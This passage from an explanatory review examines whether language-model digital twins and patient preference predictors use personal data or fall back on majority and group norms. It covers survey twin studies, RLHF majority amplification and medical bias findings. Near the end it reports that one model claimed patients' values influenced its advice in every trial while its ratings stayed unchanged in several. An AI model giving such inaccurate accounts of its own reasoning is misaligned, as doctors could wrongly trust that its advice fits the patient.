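The tests with real patients are too small to show whether a model bases its predictions on what it has been told about the person or on what it has learned about people in general. The clearest tests come from outside medicine and use digital twins of survey respondents. A digital twin here is a language model given data about one person and asked to answer as that person would. Survey researchers often have hundreds of answers from each respondent, so they can give a model some of those answers and check its predictions against the rest.

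The basic test runs the same model with three different prompts. The first contains everything the researchers know about the person, the second only demographics (for example, that Susan is a 78-year-old woman with a certain education and religion), and the third nothing about the person. If the model's predictions are hardly more accurate with the full data than with the empty prompt, it is mostly repeating what it would say about anyone. If they are more accurate than with the empty prompt but not than with demographics alone, it is treating Susan as a typical member of her group.

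### Three scores that can disagree

Many twin studies give credit for near misses, so their accuracy is not the share of exact matches:

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between prediction and answer / range of the scale)

If Susan answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin predicts 6, the twin scores 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. Researchers also calculate the correlation across people, which is high when people who give higher answers have twins that do too. A third measure, spread, divides the standard deviation of the twins' answers by the standard deviation of the people's answers.

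Suppose five patients rate on a scale from 1 to 7 how much living as long as possible matters to them, and they answer 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

| Predictor | Predictions | Accuracy | Correlation | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer for everyone | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Right order, but too high | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Right spread, wrong people | 2, 5, 3, 1, 4 | 0.73 | 0 | 1.00 |
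| Squeezed towards the middle | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.45 |

(Correlation is strictly undefined when every prediction is the same, and researchers usually count it as 0.)

The first predictor uses no information about individual patients, but it is more accurate than the second, which ranks all five patients in the correct order. Subtracting two from each of the second predictor's answers would make them exactly right, whereas shifting all of the first predictor's answers by the same amount would not improve them. The squeezed predictor is the most accurate of the three, but its predictions for the patients at both ends are too close to the average.

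### Five hundred answers, little gain

The largest test of this kind is by Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They recruited 1,784 Americans for 19 new studies that measured 164 outcomes, such as how people felt about hiring algorithms or whether they would share a news article. The participants had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. Each participant's digital twin, which ran on GPT-4.1, answered the same new questions.

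| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

On a seven-point scale, an accuracy of 0.748 means the model's predictions were off by about 1.5 points on average. Giving the model 500 answers reduced that error by less than a tenth of a point compared with no data, and demographics alone produced most of that reduction. The difference between full data and demographics alone could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37).

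The correlations are more favourable to the twins, because they show that the extra answers helped tell people apart. But a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people, and some of that isn't personal. Twins with no personal data still scored 0.080, because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question.

The twins' clearest success was in predicting how much people felt a lack of control. The full data raised the correlation for this outcome from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the improvement.

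The twins' answers were also too similar to one another. For 154 of the 164 outcomes, they had a smaller standard deviation than the people's answers, a fault known as under-dispersion. Adding hundreds of personal answers changed the twins' predictions surprisingly little. On scales converted to run from 0 to 1, the full-data twins' answers differed by an average of 0.132 from those of the demographics-only twins, and by 0.252 from those of the people they represented. Some of the second difference is unavoidable, because people's answers contain noise that no model can reproduce.

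The twins' limited accuracy may be due to the data as much as the model. Peng and colleagues also trained XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, on other participants' answers to the same new questions, which the twins never saw. Even with answers from 650 people, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The best version of the twins, GPT-4.1 with its randomness setting at zero, reached 0.232. Switching to other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not help. Apparently, the 500 answers contained limited information about what people would say on these new topics, and the language model used a fair amount of it.

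### People at the extremes

An average over everyone can also hide how badly a model does for unusual people. To check for this, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, scored models separately on the lowest quarter, the middle half and the highest quarter of people. They gave four language models the Facebook posts of 125 users and had them complete a 60-item personality questionnaire as each user. For comparison, they ran the same models without the posts and drew scores at random from the distribution in a large earlier survey.

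GPT-4's predictions of openness, roughly a person's curiosity and taste for new ideas, had an average error of 0.50 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.68 for the random draws. But the error was about 1.1 for the least open quarter of users, 0.4 for the middle half and 0.2 for the most open quarter. A model that assumed everyone was open would show much the same pattern, because most of these users were very open (the median score was 4.25). Giving GPT-4 the users' posts reduced its average error from 0.58 to 0.50, but two smaller models, Gemma and Llama, reached 0.47 without seeing any posts.

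Random draws are also a weak baseline. If scores follow a bell curve, always predicting the mean produces about 29% less error than drawing at random, without using any more information about the person. The random-draw error of 0.68 would then fall to about 0.48, slightly below GPT-4's error when it had the posts.

Across the five traits, most models stayed close to population norms or to their default answers, especially for people with very high or low scores. GPT-4 was a partial exception. Its predictions of agreeableness improved when it had users' posts, most clearly for the least agreeable users. When Di Cursi and colleagues gave it users' actual trait scores instead of their posts, its questionnaire answers reflected those scores for extraversion and neuroticism at low, middle and high levels. The smaller models often returned to average answers even then, so a model can fail to use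 personal information even when the prompt states it directly.

Three of these four models have only seven or eight billion parameters, so newer and larger models might well do better, and 125 users is a small sample to divide into quarters. However, *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in more recent models. The models predicted how members of a Dutch survey panel would answer questions in 2023, using the members' background and earlier answers. With no personal information, GPT-5.4 exactly matched 47.8% of the answers in the panel's core surveys. Background details raised this to 50.7%, and adding a profile and relevant past answers raised it to 53.1%.

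Accuracy was lowest for divisive questions and for respondents with unusual patterns of answers, but it hardly varied by gender, age group or household type. A hospital that checked a preference predictor for bias only by age and sex could therefore judge it fair even if it was regularly wrong about patients with unusual preferences.

Jia and colleagues also found that personal data improved predictions for the group more than for individuals. The overall distribution of GPT-5.4's answers moved much closer to the real one, and a standard measure of the distance between them fell from 0.530 to 0.306. This might help a hospital plan how many beds it needs, but it doesn't help a patient if the model predicts the right mix of wishes overall and attributes them to the wrong people.

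### Knowing the questions without knowing the person

A twin can also seem to match a person because it gives popular answers. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) reports two kinds of correlation for twins drawn from the same American panel. One compares the twins' answers with people's answers to a single question, across different people, as in the table of five patients. The other compares one person's answers with their twin's across many questions. The correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and in about half of the tasks they were no better than random. The correlations across questions were medium to large.

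The second kind of correlation can be high even if the model has no information about the individual. Nearly every patient would rate good pain relief above good hospital food, so a twin that does the same will correlate well with almost all of them. Peng and colleagues point out that the first version of the interview study by Park and colleagues reported this kind, which is one reason its results looked so much better than theirs.

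The scenario closest to medicine in Zhang and Ma is about accepting a vaccine. It tests omission bias, the tendency to prefer a harm that results from doing nothing over a smaller harm caused by acting. About 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine. Among twins built on five different models, between 0.2% and 9.4% refused, depending on the model. If 45% of the real respondents refused, even the model with the most refusals was wrong about at least 35 people in every 100.

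### Where personal data made a difference

Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, report much better results. They built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 questions that the models had not seen. One model, Qwen 3, had an accuracy of about 0.65 with no personal data, 0.706 with demographics and 0.762 with more than 700 further answers. Personal data therefore raised its accuracy by nearly 11 percentage points, compared with 1.4 in the study by Peng and colleagues. The highest correlation across people, also from Qwen 3, was 0.590, about three times as high as in Peng and colleagues' study.

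On average, two of the three models gave answers about as spread out as people's, with ratios of 0.99 and 1.07. The third model's answers were less spread out, with a ratio of 0.88.

Extra data helped most where the model's default answers were poor. Going from demographics to the full data raised accuracy by 8.6 points on the hardest third of questions and by 2.2 points on the easiest third. This is encouraging for patients with minority preferences, but the evidence is indirect. Kinzinger and Hartmann grouped the results by question difficulty rather than by respondent, so they don't show how much of the gain came from respondents with unusual answers.

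Much of the success is probably due to the kind of questions in the test. In the published breakdown, only seven of the 183 questions concerned attitudes, values or personality, and 11 concerned health and care. Most of the others were about work, income, housing, family or migration. Facts like these constrain one another. If someone rents their home, for example, a model can rule out a mortgage on it. Information that someone is religious and likes to plan ahead doesn't similarly settle whether they would accept a ventilator.

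The format of the data mattered as well. With the full data, all three models were more accurate when given raw questions and answers than when given a written summary, by 0.3 to 9.8 points. For example, one respondent was asked whether she gets annoyed when others take her attention away, and chose "does not apply at all", the lowest of several levels. The summary said only that she does not react annoyed, leaving out how strongly she felt. Other studies found that summaries do less harm, and *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) takes the mixed evidence to mean that the organisation of the data matters as well as the amount.

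### The case for interviews

The work of Park and colleagues, whose models used two-hour interviews, is a stronger precedent for building a P4. Earp and colleagues cite the models' normalised accuracy of about 85% and argue by analogy that a model able to infer people's other preferences should be able to infer their medical ones, given the right data and further research. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) compares the 85% with about 70% for models given only demographics, so the interviews added about 15 percentage points.

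The latest version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, includes a direct reply to Peng and colleagues. For 200 participants, Park and colleagues checked whether each twin's answers were closer to the participant's own or to those of a generic twin with no personal data.

| Information about the person | Same answer as the generic twin | Same answer as the person |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 75% | 61% |
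| Interview and survey answers | 64% | 73% |

Twins given only demographics resembled the generic twin more than the person, as Peng and colleagues had found. Twins given the interview and survey answers resembled the person more. The spread of their answers also rose, from 70% of the human standard deviation to 87%. Several of the researchers have founded or hold shares in companies that simulate people with AI, so they have a financial interest in the result, but they also published tests in which the twins did badly.

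Part of the disagreement with Peng and colleagues comes from the scoring. Park and colleagues counted only exact matches on their main survey, where random guessing scores 35%. Peng and colleagues gave credit for near misses, which raises the score for random guessing to 0.629 and leaves less room for personal data to show an effect. Scoring can't explain the whole disagreement, though, because the correlations in their study were low too.

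Interview length doesn't seem to explain the accuracy. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Predictions from survey answers alone were almost as accurate as those from the full interviews, at 69.3%.

A better explanation is how closely the data matched the questions. The interviews and the survey the twins had to complete both covered people's families, work, religion and political views. The researchers estimated that the interviews directly stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. Personality and reasoning tests are much less informative about how someone feels about a hiring algorithm. Zhang and Ma similarly found that a selection of the most relevant information predicted personality nearly as well as all the information they had.

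Five economic games from the same study support this explanation. Participants made choices that affected how much real money they and others received, such as how much to share with a stranger. The twins used the same interviews and model as before, but personal data no longer helped. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 with interviews and survey answers, 0.27 with demographics, and 0.28 when predicting the average choice for everyone. People weren't choosing at random, since their own choices two weeks later differed by only 0.21. What participants said about themselves in the interviews was apparently a poor guide to what they did with money at stake.

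### From surveys to treatment choices

None of these studies tested decisions about medical treatment, so their accuracy figures should not be applied to patients. Relevant data probably matters for patients too, though. A P4 built from Susan's messages to her friends would resemble the twins built from Facebook posts, and would probably give close to the average answer for a woman her age. A twin built from an interview with her about surgery, dependence and how she weighs length of life against quality of life would have a better chance of predicting her choice, as P4-DT apparently did after learning from patients' answers to similar scenarios.

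Even then, the economic games are a reason for caution. Far more is at stake in a treatment decision than in a survey answer, and someone who calmly tells an interviewer she would refuse a ventilator may decide differently when she can't breathe.

Developers could test how much of this applies to medicine by running the same comparison on treatment choices, giving the model a patient's full data, only demographics, or no data. They could report the results separately for patients who disagree with the majority.

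## Why do language models fall back on majority views?

A model may give Susan the common answer even when its prompt describes her values. Three steps could be responsible. Developers train the model on a huge collection of text and then tune it on people's ratings of its answers. A user later gives it some information about one person. Theory explains fairly well why the first two steps would favour common answers, but it is less certain why information about the person often does so little to correct them.

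### Which norm?

When a model ignores Susan's values, its answer could be what most patients want, what medical guidelines and textbooks recommend, or the model's own default, which is the answer it gives when the prompt contains nothing about the patient's wishes. These three answers are often the same, so they are easy to confuse.

The breast cancer figures show that doctors greatly overestimated how many patients made keeping the breast a top priority. A model that learned about breast cancer mainly from doctors' writing could repeat that mistake. The digital twins in the vaccine scenario refused far less often than people typically do. Their answers were closer to standard public-health advice than to the population norm, though the test doesn't show why.

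A model's default may match neither what most patients want nor what guidelines recommend. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) found that when no preferences were stated, some models recommended more aggressive treatment than others for the same patients, so they cannot all have been returning what most patients want. Researchers can check what a default matches by running the model without the patient's wishes and comparing its answer with both a patient survey and the relevant guideline. Di Cursi and colleagues did part of this for personality.

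### What pretraining preserves

In pretraining, a model assigns a probability to each possible next word in a text. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next word, a measure called cross-entropy.

Suppose 100 otherwise identical passages describe a patient, and 70 continue with "accepted" and 30 with "refused". A model that gives "accepted" a 70% probability has an average penalty of 0.61. One that gives it 99% has an average penalty of 1.39, because each of the 30 refusals adds a large penalty. A model therefore minimizes its penalty by matching the proportions in the text. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) make this argument and suggest that the loss of minority views comes mostly from later training.

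Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, blame cross-entropy because it rewards a model for producing more probable text. That seems too strong, since the cross-entropy penalty is lowest when the model gives minority views their true share of the probability. But those views can still disappear when someone uses the model. If the software always returns the most probable answer, an answer with a 70% probability appears every time. And if the prompt includes little about Susan, even a perfect model of the text would still put the probability at 70%.

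The training text also represents patients unevenly. People who write a lot about feeding tubes may be doctors, campaigners or relatives, and someone who has lived with one for years may have written nothing. There are also fewer examples of how people with rare views talk, which probably makes those people harder for a model to recognise.

Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to opinion surveys with those of real people, before and after the training that follows pretraining. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two sets of answers have identical proportions. After the later training, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for Llama 2 13B and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B. The distance between Americans and Japanese people was 0.26, so even the pretrained models matched Americans less closely than Japanese people did. Later training increased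 the distance in every case except GPT-3 on a personality questionnaire. The comparison covers everything developers did after pretraining, so it does not isolate the effect of ratings.

*VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) found a similar narrowing on health questions. Entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability more evenly over the possible answers, fell for seven of the eight models tested. For Gemma 7B, it fell from 1.54 to 0.33.

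### How a 70% majority becomes near-unanimity

Developers usually tune a model on ratings through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. Developers fit a reward model, which scores each answer, to everyone's comparisons at once. They then tune the language model to produce answers that score highly.

The reward model normally uses the same logit formula as a discrete choice experiment, with an answer's score r in place of an option's utility. If 70% of raters prefer A, the score gap that fits best is the logarithm of the odds:

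r_A − r_B = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

So far the minority has not disappeared, because anyone who knows the gap can work back to 70%. The trouble comes in the next step. Developers tune the language model to maximise its average score minus a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. The penalty has a weight, β, and the best possible result is

odds of A over B after tuning = odds before tuning × e^((r_A − r_B) / β)

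With β = 0.1 and even odds at the start, the odds after tuning are e^8.47, or about 4,800 to 1. Tuning has raised the raters' odds of 0.7/0.3 (about e^0.85) to the tenth power. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove the general result in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* and report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1.

| Raters who prefer A | Model gives A when β = 1 | Model gives A when β = 0.1 |
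|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 99.98% |

This theorem describes the best possible end point of training, which real training may not reach. The amplification can also be useful. In one widely used set of ratings, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues note that researchers attribute much of this to random error. If 70% of raters spot the correct drug dose and 30% misread the question, a model should give the correct dose every time. But the formula also amplifies the majority answer when the 30% understood the question and want something different.

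The tuned model's answers also depend on the pretrained model's probabilities. Suppose the pretrained model gives answer A a 99% probability, but 70% of raters prefer B. With a penalty of β = 1, the tuned model favours A by 42 to 1, but with β = 0.1 it favours B by 48 to 1. The size of the penalty therefore determines whether the tuned model favours the answer most common in the pretraining text or the one most raters prefer. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, where a minority preference almost disappears, and reports it in experiments with two small models.

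### What the reward model doesn't see

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rating but isn't in the reward model's input. In their example, a company tunes a college admissions chatbot on its customers' ratings. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention them less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority but deprives poorer students of information they badly need.

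A comparison records which answer a rater prefers, but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit of each answer from comparisons alone. If 30% of raters dread a treatment and would refuse it, while the other 70% would accept it but hardly mind either way, their comparisons look the same as if the 70% strongly wanted it and the 30% hardly minded.

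The majority view that a model falls back on is also the view of most of its raters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooled ratings from an unrepresentative group of contractors don't represent society's preferences. For example, healthy working-age contractors could easily disagree with 80-year-olds about when to use a ventilator.

Hidden context better explains what a model assumes by default than why it fails to use what a patient has said. If the prompt states that Susan dreads surgery, her values are no longer hidden. Most raters judging which answer suits her might then prefer the one that recommends hormone therapy, and training on their pooled ratings would teach the model to follow her values. This depends on the raters setting aside what they would want themselves, which surrogates often fail to do.

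### The answer with the fewest opponents

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a score used in voting. Here, an answer's score is the average probability that a rater prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. When there are more than two possible answers, the top-ranked one may therefore not be the majority's first choice.

Suppose 100 raters rank four answers to Susan's question about breast cancer treatment.

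| Answer | Rank for 55 raters | Rank for 45 raters | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the surgery | 1 | 3 | 70% |
| Discuss both treatments with your doctor | 2 | 1 | 82% |
| Have hormone therapy | 3 | 2 | 48% |
| Have no treatment | 4 | 4 | 0% |

Most raters want the model to recommend surgery, but under the Borda rule the advice to discuss both treatments scores highest because nobody ranks it below second. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the rule favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, and that critics have long complained that it rewards blandness.

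Halpern and colleagues note that their result holds exactly only if the developers know how raters would judge every pair of answers and the reward model can give each answer any score. Many developers also reduce each set of ratings to a majority vote before fitting the reward model. This produces a different voting rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win and would put surgery first. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) show in *Differential Voting* that changing the formula used to fit the reward model also changes the voting rule. So a technical choice made without patients in mind could determine whether Susan reads "have the surgery" or "discuss it with your doctor".

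Some evidence suggests that tuned models do give more balanced answers. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) compared the pretrained and tuned versions of Llama 2 on contested yes-or-no questions. The pretrained model mostly argued for one side, while the tuned model more often presented both and varied less from one attempt to the next. Seeing both sides helps Susan, who can weigh them herself, but S's doctors need to know which side S would have taken.

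### Why a profile may change the wording more than the choice

Suppose again that 70% of similar patients want a treatment, and that Susan makes a remark four times as likely to come from someone who would refuse it. If a model starts from the true odds of 70 to 30, her remark lowers the odds of acceptance to 0.58 to 1, so refusal is the better prediction. If a tuned model started from 4,800 to 1 instead, the same remark would lower the odds only to 1,200 to 1. It would take seven independent remarks of that strength to change the prediction.

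The wording of an answer is easier to change than its recommendation, because raters don't overwhelmingly prefer any one opening sentence and probably like answers that mention what the user said. A model could therefore open by acknowledging Susan's fear of surgery and still recommend surgery. The models in Basu's study fit this pattern, since they acknowledged patients' values every time but changed their advice only modestly.

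Nobody has shown that tuned models combine evidence in this way, but one large experiment is consistent with it. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) gave pretrained models and their tuned versions examples, such as one person's earlier survey answers, and asked for the next answer. Tuning significantly reduced accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in seven. On tests of general ability, tuning raised accuracy in eight of 24 comparisons and reduced it in only two, so the tuned models had not simply become worse at learning from examples.

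On the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs, Gemma 3 12B predicted 42.1% of individuals' answers correctly before tuning and 40.4% afterwards. But the typical probability it gave to the answer the person chose fell from about 22% to under 2% (geometric means, calculated from the published penalties), so the tuned model was far more confident when it was wrong. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that tuning may create strong expectations that examples can't override, or may train models too heavily on questions with one right answer, but they did not test either explanation.

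However, tuned models can use personal information when it is relevant. Two of the seven improvements came from predicting which chatbot answers a person would like, which is close to what tuning rewards. The twins that Park and colleagues built from interviews also resembled the person more than they resembled a generic twin. Adding more personal information is a less reliable way to improve predictions. Di Cursi and colleagues found that giving models more of a user's Facebook posts did not steadily reduce the models' errors.

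Fine-tuning a model on a small personal collection can also teach it little about the person's treatment preferences. Suppose S left 1,000 messages of 20 words each, and in one of them she wrote that she would hate to live on machines. Training penalises errors on every word equally, and 99.9% of the words are about something else, so the model could learn her spelling, jokes and greetings well and still predict the common treatment choice. Developers could repeat the important message many times in the training data, but they would first have to find it.

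### When the fallback is a group norm

Adding a patient's background to a prompt can replace the general norm with a stereotype of the patient's group. Omar and colleagues ran the largest test of this in medicine. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations (Mount Sinai, *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, 2025). The clinical details of each case stayed the same, so only the patient's background could explain a consistent difference between groups.

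The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times more often than was clinically indicated, according to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025). They were also more likely to recommend advanced scans for high-income patients.

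*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and smaller version of the study, shows that the effect depended heavily on the question. It was largest for mental health assessments. When the models judged how urgently a patient needed care, only two showed significant differences, of about 3%. The direction of the effect also varied. One small model recommended mental health assessments about 8% less often for Arab and Asian patients.

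Newer models may not have solved the problem. *New model, old risks* repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 cases. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in 100% of cases, while GPT-4o had recommended it in 41% to 73% of cases for similar groups.

These studies measured what models recommend, not what they predict patients want. Group data can help predict preferences, since some group differences are real. Italian-speaking Swiss people, for example, are more likely to want CPR. But a preference predictor makes a mistake if it applies a difference that doesn't exist, exaggerates one that does, or lets it outweigh what the patient has said. Checking for these mistakes would require the patients' own answers, which the emergency cases don't include.

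Wang and colleagues compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 people across 16 identities. The participants answered open questions, for example about immigration or what life is like for someone like them. Some answered as themselves, and others imagined how someone from another group would answer. The models answered the same questions in the role of each group.

For several groups, the models' answers were closer to outsiders' imitations than to what members of the group said. When the question was about living with impaired vision, this was true in 18 of 24 comparisons. GPT-4, playing a person with impaired vision, answered a question about immigration by mentioning that it couldn't see the crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues plausibly suggest that the answers resemble outsiders' because online text rarely identifies its author's background, so when a passage mentions a group, an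 outsider may well have written it. The models' answers were also less varied than group members' answers.

Language models could be especially likely to portray seriously ill and disabled patients as others see them, because doctors, relatives and journalists write so much about these patients. A model asked to answer as a person with dementia might describe how healthy people imagine dementia. Wang and colleagues found that using a name associated with a group, rather than the group's label, made the portrayals somewhat more accurate. Making the models' output more random increased variety, but neither change fully solved the problem.

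### Remedies in training

Developers can try to stop tuning from exaggerating the majority view. Slocum and colleagues split the penalty in two to control the variety of a model's answers separately from how far the model moves from its pretrained version. In theory, if a model starts from even odds and 70% of raters prefer answer A, one setting makes the model give A 70% of the time. But quality fell at settings that produced very varied answers, and a compromise worked best in practice.

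Matching the population's proportions does not by itself help an individual patient. If 70% of patients want a treatment, a model that randomly predicts "yes" 70% of the time will be right for only 58% of patients (0.7² + 0.3²), while one that always predicts "yes" will be right for 70%. Keeping the probability at 70% helps because evidence about the patient can still change the prediction.

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen and colleagues took the more direct approach of training models to adapt to individuals, using data from more than 40 sources, including many sets of answers that each came from one person. On the World Values Survey, Gemma 3 12B then predicted 42.6% of answers correctly, barely better than before the training. But the typical probability it gave to the person's real answer rose to about 26%. The training mostly made the model's confidence more accurate, which would still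 help a doctor decide whether to ask the family more questions.

Another option is to stop pooling the ratings. If the 70 raters who prefer A and the 30 who prefer B had separate reward models, neither group would outvote the other. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes personalised reward models for individuals, and Group Preference Optimization, a method that adapts a model to a group from limited information. But with group models, someone still has to work out which group Susan belongs to. A reward model for her alone would need many of her ratings, or would have to use other people's, which would pull its estimate of her preferences back towards the average.

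Siththaranjan and colleagues use a single reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, so that a wide range reveals disagreement. They tested it on two sets of ratings, one for helpfulness and one for avoiding harm. The text of the answers explained 89% and 77% of the variation in scores when they trained on each set separately, but only 53% when they combined the sets. A similar method could flag treatment questions on which raters want different things, though it wouldn't show which answer suits a particular patient.

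To test such remedies in health, Shetty and colleagues built VITAL, a benchmark of nearly 19,000 value-laden situations and survey questions. It covers the three kinds of pluralism that Sorensen and colleagues defined in 2024:

- Overton pluralism means presenting all the reasonable answers, such as both surgery and hormone therapy.
- Steerable pluralism means answering from a requested point of view.
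- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a population does.

Shetty and colleagues tested ModPlural, a method in which a main model draws on several others trained to represent different communities. For all eight tuned models, ModPlural covered fewer of the relevant values than a prompt asking for diverse views. ChatGPT covered 32% of them with that prompt, 27% with no special instruction and 18% with ModPlural. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which favours longer answers. ChatGPT's answers averaged about 12 sentences with the prompt and five with ModPlural. Human judges did not clearly prefer ModPlural's answers either.

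Researchers have since used VITAL to test newer methods, including *VISPA* (2026), which selects relevant values and steers the model towards them. Steerable pluralism is the closest of the three to what a preference predictor needs. But VITAL tests whether a model can answer from the viewpoint of a stated value or group, and people who share a value may still make opposite choices.

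## Does a model's advice change when patients state their values?

Suppose a patient tells a model that quality of life matters more to her than length of life. If its advice then stays the same, either the model gave her statement too little weight or its advice already suited her. Missing information about this preference can't be the explanation, because she stated it.

Basu tested this in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, using cases from 98,759 notes about patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Community health workers, pharmacists and care coordinators wrote the notes. Software flagged 69 notes that seemed to involve preference-sensitive decisions and turned some of them into 22 short vignettes. The main experiment used two vignettes, one about a chemotherapy patient with no primary care doctor and one about a patient with chest discomfort,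 anxiety and a substance use disorder.

Each vignette ended with one of 13 statements. In the control statement, the patient had expressed no preferences. The other 12 covered six subjects, with two opposite views on each.

| Subject | One patient | The opposite patient |
|---|---|---|
| Making the decision | Wants to hear every option | Wants the doctor to decide |
| Length or quality of life | Puts quality first | Wants to live as long as possible |
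| Risk | Accepts more risk for a better outcome | Wants the safest option |
| Burden | Can manage a complex plan | Needs a simple plan |
| Cost | Doesn't mind the price | Prefers cheaper options |
| Type of treatment | Wants natural approaches first | Wants conventional medicine |

GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each responded once to every combination, for a total of 104 trials (2 × 13 × 4). The models were prompted to assist a doctor and to work any stated preferences into their reasoning. Each model gave a recommendation and rated its aggressiveness from 1 (most conservative) to 5. It also reported, as true or false, whether it had acknowledged the patient's values and whether those values had influenced its advice.

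### Four measures

Basu calculated four things for each model:

- The default value orientation is the average rating when the patient states no preference.
- The value sensitivity index is the distance the rating moves from that default, divided by 4, the longest possible move on a five-point scale.
- The directional concordance rate is the share of statements that moved the rating the expected way. It covers only eight of the 12 statements, because views about burden or who decides don't clearly call for more or less aggressive treatment.
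- The value acknowledgment rate is the share of trials with a stated preference in which the model reported acknowledging it.

Claude's default rating, for example, was 2.0. When the patient wanted to live as long as possible, its average rating rose to 4.0:

sensitivity = |4.0 − 2.0| / 4 = 0.50

For the patient who put quality of life first, as Susan does, it fell only to 1.5, a sensitivity of 0.125.

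### What moved and what didn't

The last two columns show how many points each rating moved, in either direction, after the two statements about length and quality of life.

| Model | Default | Average sensitivity | Concordance | Quality first | Longest life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
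| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.13 | 0.625 | 0 | 2.0 |

All four models responded to patients' values, but unevenly. Gemini's rating did not change for a patient like Susan, but it changed by two points for one who wanted the longest possible life. Ratings from the two models with conservative defaults changed more for the patient who wanted more treatment, while ratings from the other two changed more for the patient who wanted less.

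One explanation is that a model moves less when its default already suits the patient. Gemini started at 2.0, so its rating could rise by three points but fall by only one. The index always divides by 4, although only a model starting at 1 or 5 could move that far. The average also includes the four statements that gave no clear reason to change the rating. Without them, GPT-5.2's sensitivity rises from 0.16 to 0.19 and Claude's from 0.18 to 0.22.

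Concordance counts it as a failure both when a model's rating doesn't change and when it moves in the wrong direction. Claude missed on two statements and Gemini on three, and each time the rating didn't change. GPT-5.2 also missed on two, but the published scores imply that its rating moved in the wrong direction in at least one trial, which would be worse for a patient than no movement.

Basu describes the average shifts, 0.5 to 1.1 points, as 3% to 7% of the maximum. By the study's own definition, the maximum is 4 points, so the shifts are about 13% to 27% of it. Dividing by 4 twice gives the smaller percentages. The correct percentages are still modest, but about four times as large as those reported.

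Every model reported acknowledging the patient's values in every trial that included them, as expected, since the prompt told the models to do so and they graded themselves. Claude also reported in all 24 of its trials with stated values that they had influenced its advice, but its aggressiveness rating stayed the same in at least eight. These results may be consistent, because a recommendation can change without becoming more or less aggressive. But a doctor could easily take the acknowledgment as proof that the advice fits the patient.

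### How far should the advice have moved?

The study has no benchmark for how much a model's advice should change, and the right amount surely depends on the case. A patient with chest discomfort probably needs the same first tests whether or not she prefers natural remedies. But Susan is choosing between surgery and hormone therapy, and a single sentence from her about quality of life could reasonably reverse the recommendation.

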